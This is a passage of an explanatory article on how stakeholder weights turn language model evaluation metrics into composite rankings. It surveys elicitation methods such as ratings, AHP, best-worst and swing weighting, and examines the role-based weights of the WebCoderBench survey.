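# Combining language model evaluation metrics with stakeholder weights, and how far the weights decide the ranking

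## Why a single score needs weights

Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People who test them usually report many metrics, or measured quantities, for each model, such as the share of questions it answers correctly, the share of harmful requests it refuses, the seconds it takes to reply, and the cost of a task. A company choosing a model, or a reader who only wants to know which is best, would rather have a single ranking. To produce one, the evaluator has to combine the metrics into one number, called a composite score.

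The usual method is a weighted sum:

composite score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here x₁ to xₖ are a model's results on the k metrics, and w₁ to wₖ are the weights, the multipliers that set how much each metric counts. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. If accuracy has a weight of 0.5, a ten-point gain in accuracy raises the composite by five points.

Someone has to choose those weights, and one option is to ask the stakeholders, the people or groups who use, buy, build, oversee or are affected by a model. How much their answers matter depends on how far the weights decide the ranking. The weights can decide it completely, as in this invented example. Three models have scores from 0 to 100 on accuracy, safety and speed, and the last three columns give each model's composite score under three sets of weights. Each set lists the weights for accuracy, safety and speed in that order.

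| Model | Accuracy | Safety | Speed | Equal weights | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 50 | 66.7 | **76** | 64 |
| B | 75 | 85 | 60 | 73.3 | 74 | **78** |
| C | 70 | 65 | 95 | **76.7** | 74 | 72 |

All three columns use the same measurements, but C ranks first with equal weights, A with a heavy weight on accuracy, and B with a heavy weight on safety.

Weights matter here because no model dominates another. One model dominates another when it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. A fourth model with scores of 92, 88 and 96 would dominate the other three and come first whatever the weights. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which introduced the Stanford benchmark HELM, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) observed that in a broad enough evaluation, each of two models is nearly always better than the other in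 some circumstances. Anyone who then calls one model better is weighing some circumstances against others, whether or not they say so.

### A plain average is also a choice

The plain average, which an evaluator might report to avoid taking a position, is the same formula with every weight set to 1/k. Its result depends on which metrics the evaluator includes, since an omitted metric has a weight of zero, and on how the evaluator happened to divide them up. Suppose the accuracy column above came from three separate tests, in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and each model scored the same on all three. If each test is counted as its own metric, the plain average covers five metrics, accuracy has a total weight of 0.6, and A wins with 76 against 74 for each of the other two models.

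Weights can also arise without anyone choosing them. On the public leaderboard LMArena, visitors enter a prompt, compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 of these votes on 53 models and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development. Programming therefore has roughly that much weight in an overall ranking of such votes, simply because of who used the site. More than a thousand prompts were just greetings, yet voters picked a winner in 79% of these cases. Jung and colleagues interpret these choices as arbitrary and as adding noise to the ranking.

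### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Rank correlation puts a number on the agreement between two rankings, from 1 for identical orders to -1 for reversed ones. The commonest version, Spearman's rho, starts from the difference d between a model's two ranks:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models. Equal weights give the order C, B, A in the example, and the safety-heavy weights give B, C, A. Model A has the same rank in both, while B and C each move by one place, so the squared differences sum to 2 and rho is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Kendall's tau counts pairs instead. Two of the three pairs keep their order and one flips, which gives (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Between the equal weights and the accuracy-heavy ones, with B and C sharing a rank of 2.5, Spearman's rho is about -0.87, close to a full reversal.

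One swap changes the rank correlation a lot when there are only three models, but with fifty the correlation can be high even if the top models all change. *Position* (2026), a paper on how evaluation scores go out of date, took the published results of 54 models on HELM Lite, a smaller successor to HELM, and ranked the models once by their average and once by their single worst result. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.89, yet their top fives had no model in common, and one model moved 21 places. Part of that difference probably comes from translation, which tends to be the worst result because its scoring method gives low numbers.

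### The steps from metrics to a ranking

A composite score with stakeholder weights takes seven steps.

1. Choose the metrics. This fixes what can count at all.
2. Elicit the weights. Elicitation is any procedure for getting people to state how much each metric matters, for instance by rating the metrics or dividing 100 points among them.
3. Pool the answers. Forty lawyers will give forty different sets of weights, and the evaluator has to merge them. Often this happens within a persona, a user role such as lawyer or developer whose members' answers the evaluator groups together. The outcome is a stakeholder profile, a full set of weights meant to represent one role or use. Researchers also write such profiles themselves, without a survey.
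4. Normalise the metrics. The three-model example is tidy in that everything runs from 0 to 100 and higher is better. Real metrics come in percentages, dollars and seconds, and for cost and delay lower is better. Normalisation puts them on a common scale.
5. Combine them, by the weighted sum or by some other rule.
6. Test whether the ranking depends on the weights. Model C leads under equal weights, but shifting a little over 0.06 of weight from speed to safety is enough to put B ahead.
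7. Report the result, ideally with the weights beside it.

### Who has set the weights

Benchmark makers have mostly chosen the weights. HELM measured seven kinds of metric, from accuracy and robustness to bias, toxicity and efficiency, on 16 core scenarios such as question answering and summarisation, but Liang and colleagues did not merge these into one number. They published a separate ranking for each metric except efficiency, which they thought meaningless to compare without also looking at accuracy. The rankings disagreed in places. T0++ was the most toxic of the 30 models tested but also among the three with the least gender bias. Liang and colleagues thought no single way of combining the metrics could suit every set of values, though they granted that single numbers are useful in practice and compared them to GDP.

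Even to rank models on accuracy alone, HELM had to combine results from 16 scenarios, and it used the mean win rate. A model's win rate in a scenario is the share of other models it beats, and the mean gives every scenario equal weight. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes this method as a Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate points for each rival ranked below it. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) explained in *HELM Lite* that they kept it because a plain average, though easy to understand, mixes scores that may not mean the same thing. A win rate can be used across different units, but nobody can interpret it without knowing which other models were compared.

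The three-model example shows both the difference and the price. With each metric counting equally, B has a mean win rate of 0.67, C has 0.5 and A has 0.33, so B comes first where the plain average put C first. Now add a model D with scores of 60, 50 and 80. D is worse than C on everything, but it beats B on speed, and its arrival lifts C into a tie with B at 0.67. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats the same weakness formally: a model's win rate can fall because a competitor improved, with its own results unchanged. (Arrow's theorem, which *Beyond Arrow* (2026) takes up for benchmarks with several metrics, rules out a flawless way to merge rankings.)

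This happens with real models too. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 35 medical benchmarks and reported both summaries. DeepSeek R1 led o3-mini on win rate (0.66 to 0.64), but o3-mini led on the plain average (0.77 to 0.75). The two rankings have a Spearman correlation above 0.9. Newer models have replaced both leaders, but the disagreement comes from the arithmetic and would arise with any models this close. Stanford CRFM has used the plain average in later work, such as *HELM Arabic* (2025).

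Artificial Analysis, a testing organisation whose rankings developers and corporate buyers watch closely, according to VentureBeat, currently sets the weights for its own Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories, each worth 25% of the score. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists every weight. The largest weights for individual evaluations, 15% each, go to a set of simulated office projects, a test of code changes to open-source software, a test of scientific work at a computer terminal, and a test of factual knowledge. The weight for factual knowledge is split into 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding made-up answers.

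These weights have changed several times within the year. The September row below adds up the weights of the individual evaluations, and the other rows give the publisher's own category figures, in per cent.

| Version (2026) | Agents, later Knowledge Work | Coding | Science | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4.1, June | 34 | 24 | 24 | 18 |
| 4.2, September | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
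| 5.0, October | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Artificial Analysis (2026) presented the June change as a shift toward agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, had the largest weight in June, at 20%. The publisher cut its weight to 10% in September and removed the test from the index in October. Because the publisher replaced tests and changed weights at the same time, the version history alone cannot show how much of a model's rise or fall came from the weights.

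A year before HELM, researchers at Facebook AI and Stanford described a leaderboard that lets users set the weights on performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness, then re-ranks the models accordingly (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021, *Dynaboard*). They drew on economics, treating users as consumers of models with different preferences. An engineer who needs a model for a small device, for example, will want a different ranking from a researcher. The default setting puts half the weight on performance and an eighth on each of the other four metrics, because equal weights would favour small, fast models that get the answers wrong.

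Their default did not remove that problem entirely. For sentiment analysis, the task of telling favourable text from unfavourable, they included a baseline that gives every input the same label. They measured fairness and robustness by altering the input and checking whether the prediction changed, so the baseline scored a perfect 100 on both. It ranked just above FastText, a small and fast text classifier, although FastText did much better on performance (53 against 36). When Ma and colleagues moved weight to speed and memory, FastText rose from last of seven to third, overtaking T5, a far larger model, while the top two kept their places.

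Jung and colleagues later built an interface in which users weight kinds of prompt instead of metrics, and tried it with ten practitioners. *User-Defined Trade-Offs in LLM Benchmarking* (Gjorgjevikj, Nikolikj and colleagues, 2025) lets decision-makers state preferences over criteria such as accuracy, model size, energy use and carbon emissions. All these approaches rely on users being able to express what they want as weights.

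Another approach is to set weights for each profession. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* sets out separate indexes for law, finance, healthcare and other fields. The legal index gives 30% to knowledge of the law and 15% to not inventing cases or statutes, while the index for strategy and operations gives only 5% to not inventing things and 35% to completing workflows across business software. The weights are based on how often each capability appears in the field's tasks, according to a catalogue of work activities. Frequency is a questionable measure of importance, though, because an invented citation might appear in very few of a lawyer's tasks and still do more damage than many clumsy summaries.

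Evaluators can survey people in the role about their preferences. Ma and colleagues suggested that future work study practitioners' preferences in different settings, such as industry and academia. Some evaluators now base their weights on survey answers, as in WebCoderBench, a benchmark for web applications written by AI.

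## How people are asked what matters

A questionnaire like WebCoderBench's is one way to get weights from people. Decision analysts, who study choices between options with conflicting strengths, have developed others since the 1970s, and so have market researchers. The methods differ in what respondents do and what their answers mean, so the same person can get quite different weights from different methods. Suppose a law firm is choosing a model and asks one of its lawyers to judge how much four metrics matter: accuracy, safety, cost and speed.

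### Ratings, points and votes

The simplest form has the lawyer rate each metric from 1 (unimportant) to 5 (essential). The evaluator then divides each rating by the total:

weight = rating / sum of all ratings

Dividing each rating by the total turns the lawyer's ratings of 5, 4, 3 and 2 into weights of 36, 29, 21 and 14 per cent. Each answer takes seconds, so the method works for long lists. Its main weakness is that the lawyer can rate everything as important. Ratings of 5, 5, 4 and 4 give weights of 28, 28, 22 and 22 per cent, which is close to a plain average. The weights also depend on how the evaluator numbers the scale. If it ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the lawyer's original answers would count as 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the weights would become 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent even though the lawyer's opinion had not changed.

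Dividing 100 points among the metrics prevents this, because every point for safety has to come from another metric. The points are the weights, say 55 for accuracy, 30 for safety, 10 for cost and 5 for speed. But respondents have to keep adjusting their numbers to reach 100, which becomes tedious with fifteen metrics. The psychologist Ward Edwards described a procedure with no fixed total in *How to Use Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement for Social Decision-Making*. The respondent gives the least important metric 10 points and scores the others relative to it. If the lawyer gives speed 10, cost 20, safety 60 and accuracy 110, dividing each score by the sum of 200 produces the same weights as before.

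An evaluator can also set weights by counting votes. In *DHP Benchmark*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models grade text. They damaged good texts in known ways, for example with typos, shuffled sentences or invented names, and checked whether the models' grades fell on metrics such as coherence, consistency and fluency. For each kind of damage, ten experts each voted for the metric it should affect most, and each metric's share of the votes became its weight. Four votes for coherence, one for consistency and five for fluency give weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5.

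Without these weights, a model could get credit for lowering its grade on any metric, even an irrelevant one. Adding them pushed the worst-case score of one small model, Llama3-8B, below the threshold for statistical significance in translation. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model had detected the faults but misapplied the metrics.

A vote share measures how many experts chose a metric, not how much it matters to them. If all ten thought typos hurt fluency slightly more than coherence, fluency would get a weight of 1 and coherence 0. The votes also show where the experts expected the damage to appear, so someone who cares mostly about coherence could still vote for fluency.

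### Rankings

Ranking metrics is easier than giving them numbers, but a ranking alone does not determine the weights. The evaluator has to choose a formula to convert the ranking into weights, and common formulas give different results. The table shows the percentage weights that three of them give to the same ranking of four metrics.

| Formula | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
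| Borda points, from 3 to 0 | 50 | 33 | 17 | 0 |
| Points from 4 to 1 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Rank-order centroid | 52 | 27 | 15 | 6 |

The top two rows divide each metric's points by the total. Borda points, the idea behind HELM's win rates, give the last metric nothing, so it drops out of the score. The rank-order centroid comes from a different argument. Many sets of weights fit the order "accuracy, safety, cost, speed", and with nothing else to go on, the evaluator takes their average. For the metric in place i out of k, that average is:

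weight = (1/k) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/k)

With four metrics, the most extreme sets of weights that fit the order of importance put all the weight on the top metric or split it equally among the top two, the top three or all four. The top metric gets 100, 50, 33 or 25 per cent, an average of 52 per cent.

The choice of formula for turning a ranking into weights can decide which model wins. Suppose one model leads another by 4 points on accuracy, ties with it on safety and cost, and trails by 20 points on speed. With the same ranking from the lawyer, the first model wins by 2 points under Borda weights and by about 0.8 under rank-order centroid weights, but loses by 0.4 when the criteria are given points from 4 to 1.

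Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, used rankings to build an index of how ready the world's languages are for AI tools. Experts in multilingual language technology ranked ten AI resources, putting the amount of text in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, first and the amount of audio data last. In a separate survey, experts in human–computer interaction and technology adoption ranked seven measures of digital infrastructure and ten social and economic measures. The paper mentions recruiting 30 experts from each field, but its tables of respondents list 28 and 20.

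Occhini and colleagues publish the rankings but no formula for turning them into weights, and the choice of formula changes the weights considerably. Among the ten AI resources, top-ranked web text would get 18% of the weight with points from 10 to 1, 20% with Borda points and 29% with the rank-order centroid. Borda points would also remove audio data from the index, because they give the last-ranked item zero. The experts did not rank AI resources against infrastructure or economic conditions. The researchers set the weights at that level themselves, by using an index formula that gives the three groups equal influence.

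### Comparing every pair

In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book, respondents compare two metrics at a time and decide which matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 9. A 1 means the two metrics matter equally, 3 means one matters moderately more, 5 strongly more, 7 very strongly more and 9 extremely more. Even numbers are for answers in between.

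In an example with three metrics, the lawyer gives accuracy a 3 over safety and a 5 over speed, and gives safety a 3 over speed. The evaluator enters these answers in a grid and fills the other half with their reciprocals, so safety gets 1/3 against accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Safety | Speed | Geometric mean of the row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.64 |
| Safety | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
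| Speed | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together. Dividing each mean by their sum gives the weights. The standard calculation, as He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, describe it, uses the grid's principal eigenvector. This is the set of weights w that satisfies

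A w = λ w

where A is the grid and λ is the largest number for which such weights exist. Multiplying the weights by the grid then makes them all larger by the same factor and leaves their proportions alone. For three metrics the geometric mean gives the same answer, while for four or more the two methods can differ slightly.

The lawyer's answers do not quite fit together. If accuracy matters three times as much as safety, and safety three times as much as speed, then accuracy should matter nine times as much as speed, but the lawyer gave that pair a 5. AHP measures such conflicts with a consistency ratio. In a perfectly consistent grid λ equals the number of metrics, k, and conflicts push it higher. The evaluator calculates

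consistency index = (λ − k) / (k − 1)

consistency ratio = consistency index / random index

where the random index is the average consistency index of grids filled in at random, about 0.58 for three metrics. Here λ is 3.039, so the consistency index is 0.019 and the ratio about 0.03. The usual limit is 0.1.

The ratio does detect answers that contradict each other. If the lawyer had preferred accuracy to safety by 3, safety to speed by 3, and speed to accuracy by 5, the preferences would be circular and the ratio would be about 1.6, which is less consistent than a typical random grid.

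The consistency ratio does not show whether the answers are right. A respondent who misread the form and reversed every judgement would get the same ratio of 0.03, with weights of 0.10, 0.26 and 0.64. Someone who ticked "equal" throughout to finish quickly would get a perfect score of zero. A respondent with coherent views can also fail the check. If accuracy matters five times as much as safety, and safety five times as much as speed, the consistent answer for accuracy against speed is 25. The scale stops at 9, so the best available answers give a ratio just over the limit of 0.1.

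Many respondents exceed the limit. Albrecht and Reitmann (2026), in *DCI*, asked ten software developers to compare nine factors for an index of how far to trust open-source packages. Nine factors make 36 pairs (the paper's figure of 72 counts each pair in both directions). The developers' ratios ranged from 0.05 to 0.34. Only three were below 0.1, but the published weights use the answers of all ten developers.

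People can give unusable answers even after training. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, had pairs of law students choose three to seven criteria for legal questions and then compare them. An expert in decision methods guided the students through extensive training, but the researchers still discarded 12 of the 20 sets of answers because the criteria were invalid or the comparisons inconsistent.

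Some evaluators relax the rule. He et al., who get their comparisons from language models, accept ratios up to 0.15, a limit that six of the ten developers would have met. Their program also changes answers that conflict with the rest, which lowers the ratio without adding any information about what the respondent thinks.

### Comparing only with the best and the worst

Comparing every pair of k metrics takes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so seven metrics need 21 and fifteen need 105. Rezaei (2015), in *Best-worst multi-criteria decision-making method*, proposed a method that needs only 2k − 3, or 11 for seven metrics. The respondent picks the most important metric (the "best") and the least important (the "worst"), then uses Saaty's scale to compare the best with every other metric and every other metric with the worst.

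The evaluator then looks for weights whose ratios are as close as possible to the answers, which in the original version means making the largest error as small as possible. With three metrics, the method needs the same three comparisons as AHP, so the lawyer's answers can be reused. No set of weights can make accuracy 3 times safety, safety 3 times speed and accuracy 5 times speed. The best compromise changes each ratio by 0.63, to 2.37, 2.37 and 5.63. This gives weights of 0.63 for accuracy, 0.26 for safety and 0.11 for speed, almost the same as AHP's.

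Other definitions of "close" give different weights. In *Best-Worst Method*, a review of the method's first decade, Rezaei (2026) mentions a variant that minimises the sum of the misses. For the lawyer's answers, the weights 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13 give the smallest possible sum, but so do 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11. Safety's weight is 50% higher in the second set, although both sets come from the same answers. When the answers are perfectly consistent, all these versions give the same weights.

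In the 2015 experiment, the best-worst method beat AHP on consistency and on several measures of how well the weights matched the stated comparisons. This is good evidence that respondents contradict themselves less when they answer fewer, better organised questions, but weaker evidence that the weights are closer to what respondents want, because the abstract's measures all concern the comparisons themselves. The method also depends heavily on which criteria respondents choose as best and worst, since every comparison involves one of them. Rezaei defends this design by arguing that people tend to judge things against the extremes of the range they have in mind.

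### Asking about the gap between models

All the questions so far concern importance in general, but a weighted sum needs trade-off rates between metrics. If accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and safety 0.2, one point of accuracy adds as much to the score as three points of safety. A respondent who says that accuracy is "moderately more important" has not mentioned any quantity of either.

Knowing that a respondent thinks safety matters most is not enough to set safety's weight. This is clearest when the models' safety scores barely differ. Suppose every available model scores between 95 and 97 on safety and between 70 and 90 on accuracy. One respondent who believes that safety matters most may still prefer a model with 95 for safety and 90 for accuracy to one with 97 for safety and 70 for accuracy. Another respondent with the same belief may prefer the safer model. If the safety score is the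 percentage of harmful requests refused, the safer model answers 30,000 out of a million such requests, while the other answers 50,000.

Swing weighting asks respondents to compare the gaps between the worst and best available results on each metric. The evaluator describes an imaginary model with the worst available result on every metric and asks which metric the respondent would most like to raise to its best available result. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points. The respondent then scores the other swings against it, and the evaluator divides each score by the total to get the weights.

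The three models in the opening example had accuracy scores from 70 to 90, safety scores from 60 to 85 and speed scores from 50 to 95. Suppose the lawyer gives 100 points to the safety swing, 80 to accuracy and 20 to speed. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The lawyer was judging the whole distance from the worst available result to the best, so the weights apply to results rescaled to run from 0 at the worst to 1 at the best. Model B then scores 0.62, A 0.40 and C 0.20.

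The answers also give trade-off rates. In the case where safety runs only from 95 to 97, a respondent might give 100 points to the 20-point gain in accuracy and 20 to the 2-point gain in safety. One point of accuracy is then worth 5 and one point of safety is worth 10, so this respondent values a point of safety twice as much as a point of accuracy. Safety still gets a weight of only 0.17 because it can improve by only 2 points.

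In Albrecht and Reitmann's study, for example, developers gave security the largest weight, 0.277, but all 92 packages in the test had perfect scores on both security measures. Security therefore had no effect on the ranking, though the developers may well have been right about its importance in general. Dependency management had a weight of only 0.096, but packages either passed or failed it, and it had the strongest correlation with the final score.

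Edwards and Barron (1994), in *SMARTS and SMARTER*, added swing weights to Edwards's earlier points method, in which respondents rated importance without a fixed range. Respondents score the swings as above in SMARTS but only rank them in SMARTER, where the evaluator converts the ranks to weights using the rank-order centroid. SMARTER is a useful compromise for people who know which improvement they want first but cannot say how much more they want it.

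Swing weights have to be updated when a new model changes the range of scores. If a new model arrives with a safety score of 80, the gap between the best and worst safety scores grows from 2 points to 17, and the old weight no longer applies because respondents gave it for the 2-point gap. The evaluator has to ask them again or recalculate the weight from the trade-off rates, which assumes that every point of safety is worth the same. The method also works only if respondents take the range into account, and experiments have tested whether they do.

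### Inferring weights from choices

In a discrete choice experiment, respondents see two or three hypothetical models, each described on every metric, and pick the one they would use. One model might have 90% accuracy and take four seconds to reply, while another has 85% accuracy and takes one second. After a series of such choices, the evaluator estimates the weights that best explain them, without asking respondents to state any weights. Market researchers group this with related techniques under the name conjoint analysis.

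The usual calculation gives each option a value, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ, where the x's are its results and the b's are the unknowns. It then assumes that people usually choose the option with the higher value but sometimes do not:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B))

A computer finds the b's that make the observed choices most likely. Suppose they are 0.10 for each percentage point of accuracy and −0.20 for each second of delay. A second of delay cancels out two points of accuracy. A model that is five points more accurate but two seconds slower has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so respondents should choose it about 52% of the time. If the real models differ by up to 20 points and five seconds, the full gaps are worth 2.0 and 1.0. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.67 for accuracy and 0.33 for delay.

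Choosing between whole options is closer to what a buyer does than scoring abstract qualities, and it gives trade-off rates directly. The choices are still hypothetical, and Ryan (1996), in *Using Consumer Preferences*, a paper on conjoint analysis in health care, discusses the objection that people might behave differently if the decisions were real. Another objection was that supporters of free health care might dislike any study that traded price against quality. Ryan reports that research in other fields had reached generally favourable conclusions about the method, provided the studies were well designed.

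Asking people directly for their weights can work better than inferring the weights from comparisons between whole products. Netzer and Srinivasan (2011), in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences*, tested a direct method that bases each question on earlier answers, using digital cameras with 12 attributes and laptops with 14. In a separate validation task, it predicted people's choices substantially better than adaptive conjoint analysis, in which software chooses product comparisons based on earlier answers. It also predicted them better than the traditional way of asking directly. The

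 difficulty of comparing whole products with a dozen or more attributes may partly explain the difference. Most people have some idea of what they want from a laptop, though, so the result might not carry over to metrics that respondents have never thought about, such as robustness to reworded prompts.

### Burden and meaning

The table compares the methods. The limits in the last column are rules of thumb, because they depend on how patient the respondents are and how well they know the metrics.

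| Method | Judgements for 4, 7 and 15 metrics | What the answers provide | Manageable number of metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance ratings | 4, 7, 15 | An order with rough distances | Dozens |
| Dividing 100 points | 4, 7, 15 | Shares of a total | About 10 |
| Ranking | One ordering | An order only | About 10 |
| AHP | 6, 21, 105 | Ratios of importance | About 7 |
| Best-worst method | 5, 11, 27 | Ratios of importance | About 10 |
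| Swing weighting | 4, 7, 15 | Values of specific improvements | About 10 |
| Discrete choice experiment | Often 8 to 16 choices per person, whatever the number of metrics | Trade-off rates, usually for a group | About 6 |

Grouping the metrics makes a long list more manageable. Sorting fifteen metrics into three groups of five reduces the number of AHP comparisons from 105 to 33, with three between the groups and ten within each. But respondents then have to compare whole groups, and a vague label such as "trustworthiness" can mean different things to different people.

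Ratings are easy to collect in a large survey, but they provide the least information about trade-offs. AHP and the best-worst method produce ratios that look precise, but they don't specify how much of each metric the respondent is comparing. Swing weighting and choice experiments suit a weighted sum better. An evaluator with thirty metrics could use ratings to shorten the list, then use swing weighting on the rest.

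Many evaluators who recommend these methods have not yet used them. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (Ahuja, 2026) scores language models' work on investment-banking tasks from 0 to 5 on seven metrics, including factual accuracy, links to evidence and usefulness for a decision. It gives default weights for five kinds of task. Numerical consistency, for example, gets 0.25 when a model extracts figures from a prospectus and 0.05 when it drafts a memo. Ahuja, who works in investment banking, describes these weights as informed by practitioners but "not empirically derived".

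Ahuja recommends five methods to anyone who needs better weights. AHP and the best-worst method rely on experts' judgements. Two others, principal component analysis and entropy weighting, calculate weights from statistical patterns in the scores, so they involve no stakeholders. They can weight a metric heavily simply because models' results on it vary, whether or not bankers care about it.

Ahuja considers the remaining method the most rigorous. A bank would record which outputs its reviewers accept or reject, then calculate how strongly each metric predicts the decision. This works like a choice experiment with real choices, which addresses the concern that people behave differently in surveys. But it requires months of records, and the resulting weights reflect the reviewers' habits. It also cannot weigh a metric that hardly varies. If nearly every output cites its sources properly, the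 records contain little evidence of how much citations matter.

The paper's headline scores use equal weights, which put Llama 3.3 70B at 3.15 and three stronger models at 4.09 to 4.31. Ahuja argues that any reasonable weights would still leave Llama well behind. That is convincing, but first place is less secure. On the task of finding precedents in bond documents, equal weights put Claude Sonnet 4.6 ahead of GPT-5.5, by 4.74 to 4.71. The paper's own default weights for retrieval tasks put GPT-5.5 ahead on the same scores, by 4.74 to 4.65, mainly because they favour linking to evidence and avoiding unsupported claims. Both margins are tiny, and the scores come from only five queries, which Sonnet 4.6 itself graded.

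## From survey answers to weights for each role

Ahuja's default weights rest on one practitioner's judgement. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) based the weights in *WebCoderBench* on a survey of 141 people in seven job roles. They also published the weights for each role, so readers can check how much the choice of role changes the ranking.

### The benchmark

WebCoderBench tests how well language models build web applications from a user's description. Liu and colleagues sampled 5,000 real requests from a week of use of a company's online model service, and kept 1,572 after removing duplicates and unclear or incomplete requests. One user, for example, wanted a minimalist timer in tomato red that plays a sound when the time runs out. For each request, three language models drafted checklists of what the application must contain, and human experts merged and corrected them.

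Liu and colleagues group 24 metrics, each scored from 0 to 100, into nine "perspectives". Six concern general quality: code, visual design, content, performance, accessibility and maintainability. The other three, the "alignment" perspectives, measure how well the application's functions, appearance and content match the request. Each alignment perspective has a single metric, the share of checklist items that a language model judges the application to satisfy.

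Liu and colleagues tested 12 models and two agents, Manus and MiniMax Agent. They had to enter requests into the agents by hand, so they tested the agents on only 165 requests. No system came first on every metric. All 14 systems are now old. In November 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench*, another test of building web applications, were all newer.

### From rankings to weights

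The survey ran for three days inside the company that supplied the requests. Respondents first ranked the nine perspectives by importance, then ranked the metrics within each perspective that had more than one, which meant six short lists instead of one list of 24. Of the 1,076 people who opened the questionnaire, 899 answered it. Liu and colleagues discarded every response that took two minutes or less, which left 141.

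The published questionnaire has no question about the respondent's job, so the roles must come from somewhere else, perhaps company records. It also asks people to answer as a real end user would. A lawyer who followed that instruction was describing what users want from a web application, which may differ from what the legal department wants.

Liu and colleagues turned the rankings into weights with a Borda count. They do not state how many points each place earns, but the designers' weights, which come from only two people, fit a scale from 8 points for the top perspective to 0 for the last. On that scale each respondent gives out 36 points, so the two designers gave out 72. Visual quality got 15 of these, or 20.8%, which means one designer ranked it first and the other second.

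On this scale no perspective can get more than 8/36 of the weight, or 22.2%, even if everyone ranks it first.

The second ranking divides a perspective's weight among its metrics:

metric's weight = perspective's weight × metric's share of the points within the perspective

Maintainability, for instance, has a weight of 9.6% and two metrics, the amount of unused code and of explanatory comments. Working backwards from the published scores gives weights of about 4.3% for unused code and 5.3% for comments. Each respondent's first choice gets 1 point and the other metric gets 0, so about 55% of respondents must have ranked comments first.

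The table gives the published weights in per cent, with the number of respondents in each role.

| Perspective | All (141) | Developers (23) | Quality assurance (15) | Data scientists (21) | Product managers (19) | Operations (39) | Legal (22) | Designers (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code quality | 12.0 | 13.5 | 13.3 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 10.3 | 11.9 | 5.6 |
| Visual quality | 9.0 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 9.9 | 8.2 | 20.8 |
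| Content quality | 12.1 | 10.6 | 13.1 | 12.4 | 9.2 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 6.9 |
| Performance | 11.5 | 8.6 | 11.7 | 11.1 | 9.5 | 13.1 | 13.5 | 5.6 |
| Accessibility | 9.9 | 8.7 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 9.2 | 9.3 | 10.5 | 11.1 |
| Maintainability | 9.6 | 11.2 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 11.7 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Functional alignment | 13.8 | 14.7 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 17.3 | 13.8 | 14.0 | 16.7 |
| Visual alignment | 9.7 | 9.2 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.4 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 18.1 |
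| Content alignment | 12.5 | 14.9 | 12.4 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 11.7 | 13.1 | 9.7 |

Liu and colleagues find that these preferences match intuition. Designers care about looks, people who work with code care more about code quality and maintainability, and operations and legal staff care more about content and performance. The table mostly supports this, although quality assurance staff value content about as much as operations staff do. Every role gives functional alignment high importance, but visual alignment is below an equal share (11.1%) for every role except designers. The table therefore only partly supports Liu and colleagues' claim that every role gives consistently high importance to all three alignment perspectives.

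### Why the pooled weights are so even

The pooled weights range from 9.0% to 13.8%, not far from the equal weight of 11.1%, but they are too uneven to be pure chance. If all 141 people had ranked the perspectives at random, a weight would typically be within about 0.6 points of 11.1%. Functional alignment is 2.7 points above that figure, and visual quality is 2.1 points below it.

Very different sets of answers could produce weights like these. Suppose 31 people gave the same ranking and the other 110 clicked at random. On average, the top perspective would get 13.6% and the bottom one 8.7%. The weights would be the same if everyone answered carefully, but 86 people chose one ranking and 55 chose exactly the reverse. The averages would hide both the random answers in the first case and the company's split between two strong opinions in the second. The paper reports only totals, so readers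 can't tell these cases apart without the individual answers.

A Borda count cannot record the view that everything is about equally important, because every respondent has to put something first and something last. Nearly equal pooled weights therefore do not necessarily mean that respondents share that view.

### Recomputing the ranking for each role

Liu and colleagues rank the systems only with the pooled weights. Neither the main text nor the appendices give a ranking for each role or test what other weights would do. The published figures are detailed enough to fill most of that gap, because the results table lists how much each perspective adds to each system's total. For another set of weights, the calculation is

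new contribution = published contribution × new weight / pooled weight

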